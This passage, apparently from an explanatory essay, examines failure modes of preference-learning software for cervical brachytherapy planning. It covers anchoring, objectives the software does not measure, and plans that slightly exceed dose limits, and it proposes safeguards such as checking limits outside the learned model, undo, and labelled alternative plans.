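A preview mode would solve much of this. The oncologist could loosen a limit, look at the resulting plans and return to her previous settings. The software would update its model of her preferences only if she pressed a button to confirm the change. It would learn more slowly because it would have less feedback, but it would be right about her preferences more often.

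### A search that settles too early

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first value or option one sees. A system that learns from the clinician can reinforce this tendency, because her early answers determine which plans the software computes next, and those plans influence what she thinks is possible.

Starting points can strongly affect the result. When Guberina and colleagues asked physicians to correct AI-drawn outlines, as described in the previous section, about 70% of the original error remained on average. Starting points might matter even more in planning, because physicians can partly see the right outline on the scan, whereas the choice between two good plans has no right answer. This is only an analogy, though, and Chen and colleagues didn't start the same clinician from different plans to see whether she reached the same final plan.

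Active-MoSH has some protection against narrowing. In the example above, about one in six of the weights it draws for its search would still strongly favour the bladder. The clinician can also go back to plans from the first round, which were made before the software had learned anything.

The software tries to show a good plan for every set of weights, but this protects the clinician less than it seems to, because the software compares its selection with the best plan in its own pool, not the best plan the patient could have. Suppose early feedback has filled the pool with high-coverage plans, and the one with the lowest bladder dose has 97.7% coverage and a bladder dose of 470 cGy. If an oncologist's true weight on coverage is 0.25, showing her that plan preserves 100% of the value in the pool, so the software would measure no loss. But a plan with 95% coverage and 432 cGy is also achievable,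 and by her weights the 470 cGy plan is worth only 66% as much.

C-MoSH, the component that looks for overlooked plans, doesn't fully solve this. It searches near the current plan, so it is unlikely to reveal that the oncologist should have been considering a quite different balance from the start. It also takes most of its limits from the software's estimates, so a wrong estimate can make it search in the wrong place.

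The simulations provide little evidence that C-MoSH counteracts anchoring. Chen and colleagues assumed that a user who sees an improved plan from C-MoSH becomes more confident and moves the sliders 5% further, which builds some of the benefit into the test. They acknowledge that C-MoSH's effect on people is hard to simulate. In their user study, people using C-MoSH behaved more confidently. If a check covers only neighbouring plans but makes people confident about the whole search, it could make an early mistake harder to notice.

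A better check would be to run a second search that keeps the oncologist's limits but ignores what the software has inferred about her weights. If she still prefers her plan to the best ones from that search, she has a stronger reason to trust it. ALMo could do this with fairly little extra computation, because it computes a coarse grid of plans before any learning begins and could keep some of them for a final comparison.

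Researchers could measure anchoring directly by giving the same clinicians the same past patients several weeks apart, starting once from a plan with high coverage and once from a plan with a low bladder dose. If the final plans differed systematically with the starting plan, the system would be amplifying the effect of whichever plan it happened to show first. Clinicians don't always repeat their own choices, so the experiment would also need some sessions that began from the same plan both times.

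### An objective that nobody listed

Clinicians can't use feedback to express a preference about something the software doesn't measure. The clearest documented failure is PNaV, the earlier brachytherapy tool without hot-spot control, whose plans had major deficiencies in 18 of 20 cases. PNaV doesn't learn, so its results show only the harm from a missing objective. The claim that learning could add further problems is an inference.

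Preference learning could worsen the effect of a missing objective by attributing the clinician's choice to the wrong cause. Suppose the oncologist is choosing between a plan with 98% coverage and 480 cGy to the bladder and one with 96% and 440 cGy. She rejects the first because of a hot spot in the vaginal wall, which isn't on the list of objectives. The software records only that she chose less coverage and a lower bladder dose, so it raises the bladder's weight. The next plans give up more coverage to spare the bladder, and they may have the same hot spot. If she rejects those too, the software raises the bladder's weight further.

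Asking the clinician to adjust aims and limits instead of choosing between plans reduces this problem. But with no slider for the hot spot, she might tighten a different limit, hoping to shift the dose.

The dose map is the main safeguard. ALMo's viewer shows each plan in three standard planes, along with the slices containing the highest doses in the cervical, vaginal and needle regions. In a test on five past cases, Chen and colleagues could judge 10 of 15 plans with this viewer alone. The viewer was especially useful for quickly rejecting plans with a bad dose shape or excessive hot spots. They typically rechecked plans that looked acceptable in conventional software.

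That second look is important because the viewer chooses half of its slices from regions the developers listed in advance. A hot spot outside those regions might appear in one of the three standard views, or in none. If the oncologist spots something on the map, the published method has no way to record it, because the software learns only from aims and limits.

A simple improvement to planning systems would be to adapt the questionnaire in Cagni and colleagues' study. After scoring each plan, the observers said what most needed improvement: the targets, one of two groups of organs, unspecified normal tissue, or nothing. A planning system could offer a similar button for "something not on this list". Pressing it should stop the software from updating the weights on that plan and let the oncologist mark the area on the scan, so that the optimiser can treat it as a new structure. In brachytherapy,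 this step would take a few minutes of the patient's time, but several more rounds of misdirected search could take longer.

Evaluations can leave out objectives as well. In the Active-MoSH brachytherapy study, the interface displayed the dose around the needles, but the final score did not include it, so a method could have scored better with a plan that was worse in that region.

### When the limit isn't quite the limit

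Plan B in the first section's table, which ALMo generated, gives the bowel 466.27 cGy, although the limit is 464 cGy.

The excess is 2.27 cGy, or about half a percent, which is unlikely to matter to the patient. But under the grading scheme that Chen and colleagues used for ALMo's other plans, exceeding an organ's limit counts as a major deficiency.

ALMo's paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Any of the time-saving approximations from the section on learning could contribute to it: the smooth substitute for D2cc, the interpolated values that guide the search, or the sample of voxels.

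In the published algorithm, the software adds each real plan to the pool without first checking its doses against the limits. The utility function should give a plan that breaks a limit a score of minus infinity, so that plan should add nothing to the selection, but it still appears on the screen.

Another of the ten plans for the same patient covers 88.1% of the target, below the starting limit of 90%. That could be a second violation, but the paper doesn't show which coverage limit applied, and the clinician may have lowered it.

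The approximations sometimes err on the safe side. When Chen and colleagues tested how well ALMo converts aims and limits into caps, the resulting organ doses tended to fall below the intended values.

Active-MoSH goes further by treating the limit itself as uncertain. In the earlier example, an entry of 550 cGy moved its estimate of the bladder limit only from 601 to about 576 cGy. The gap can grow if the oncologist waits. Suppose she studies plans for four rounds without changing anything, and each unchanged round counts like another entry of 601 cGy. When she then enters 550 cGy, the estimate falls only to

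(5 × 601 + 550) ÷ 6 = 592.5 cGy.

The clinician might have waited because she was examining the bladder carefully, and the software would have become less responsive to her conclusion. This calculation assumes a strength for the "no change" signal that the paper doesn't specify, but any version that makes the software more certain will have the same kind of effect.

The search can also be too coarse to follow a request. In the Active-MoSH brachytherapy study, the search could change its settings in steps of 0.05 for the target and the main organs, but only in steps of 0.30 for the hot-spot regions. Each setting multiplies a reference value, so if the reference for the vaginal mucosa were 1,000 cGy, neighbouring caps would be 300 cGy apart. The oncologist couldn't then expect an accurate response to a request to lower the cap by 100 cGy.

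The remedy is simpler than the others. Before showing a plan, ordinary software outside the learned model should check the plan's full-resolution doses against the limits exactly as the oncologist typed them. A plan at 466.27 cGy would then fail a limit of 464 cGy, whatever the model had inferred.

Hiding every plan that exceeds a dose limit might be too strict, since the oncologist might accept another 2 cGy for better coverage. The software could list separately any plans that slightly exceed the limit, label them as such, and require her to raise the limit before approving one. Plans from C-MoSH, which loosens a limit on purpose, should carry the same label.

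### What each safeguard would cost

Most of these protections are ordinary software features, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking limits outside the learned model | A plan that breaks a limit unnoticed | A limit that nobody set, or a wrong outline |
| Visible and editable preferences | A wrong inference that stays hidden | Preferences that the clinician can't put into numbers |
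| Deliberately different alternatives | A search that stays near the first answers | Differences on an unlisted objective |
| Preview and undo | A look or a slip that counts as a wish | The effect of the first plans on the clinician herself |
| No carry-over without consent | One patient's priorities shaping another's plan | Mistakes within a single session |

The limit check should come first, because it is cheap, takes almost no time and doesn't depend on understanding the clinician.

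Visible preferences would help only if the oncologist can interpret them. The ALMo screens that Chen and colleagues describe show the aims, limits and plans, but not the inferred weights. "Coverage 0.75" wouldn't mean much to most people, but an exchange rate might. In the example of the loosened limit, once coverage is above its aim and the bladder dose is between its aim and limit, a coverage weight of 0.75 means accepting up to 18 cGy more to the bladder for one more point of coverage, while a weight of 0.25 means accepting only 2 cGy more. An oncologist who had just turned down a higher bladder dose could see that 18 cGy was wrong and correct it.

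The clinician might accept whatever number the software displayed, particularly since clinicians' fine-grained preferences are so unstable. Asking for her own exchange rate before showing the inferred one would reduce that risk but would add another question.

Different alternatives take up screen space and take time to examine, but reserving one place in five for a plan that suits weights the software rates as unlikely seems reasonable. The software should label that plan and show how it differs, so that the oncologist doesn't mistake it for a bad recommendation.

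Undo is easy to build because the software's belief is a product with one term for each round of feedback. Removing a term and rescaling the rest erases what the software learned from that round. In the example, removing the terms for the two slider moves would return all three weights to 0.33. The oncologist will still have seen the plans, though, and may keep comparing other plans with them.

Carry-over between patients is the hardest of these to judge because it has advantages. Dias and colleagues point out that when someone makes similar decisions repeatedly, software can learn from the earlier ones, suggest a choice, and update itself if the person disagrees. An oncologist would then not have to teach the system the same thing every day. Wheeler and colleagues' method also applies one balance to many patients, but the hospital chooses that balance openly and knows where it came from.

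Active-MoSH and ALMo avoid the problem by starting every session afresh. If a future version kept the probabilities from the loosened-limit example, the next session would begin with a 51% probability on the highest coverage weight. With the pair of plans from the section on learning, the next oncologist would have to choose the bladder-sparing plan about three times to make the two extreme weights roughly equally probable again. She wouldn't know why the early plans favoured coverage, and her patient might be the one whose bladder had already received radiation.

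A hospital that wants the convenience of preference learning could offer the oncologist her own past weights as an optional starting point. The screen should show which kinds of patients they came from, and the software should leave out weights from sessions in which she tightened a limit for a reason specific to one patient. It can identify those sessions only if it prompted her to record the reason at the time.
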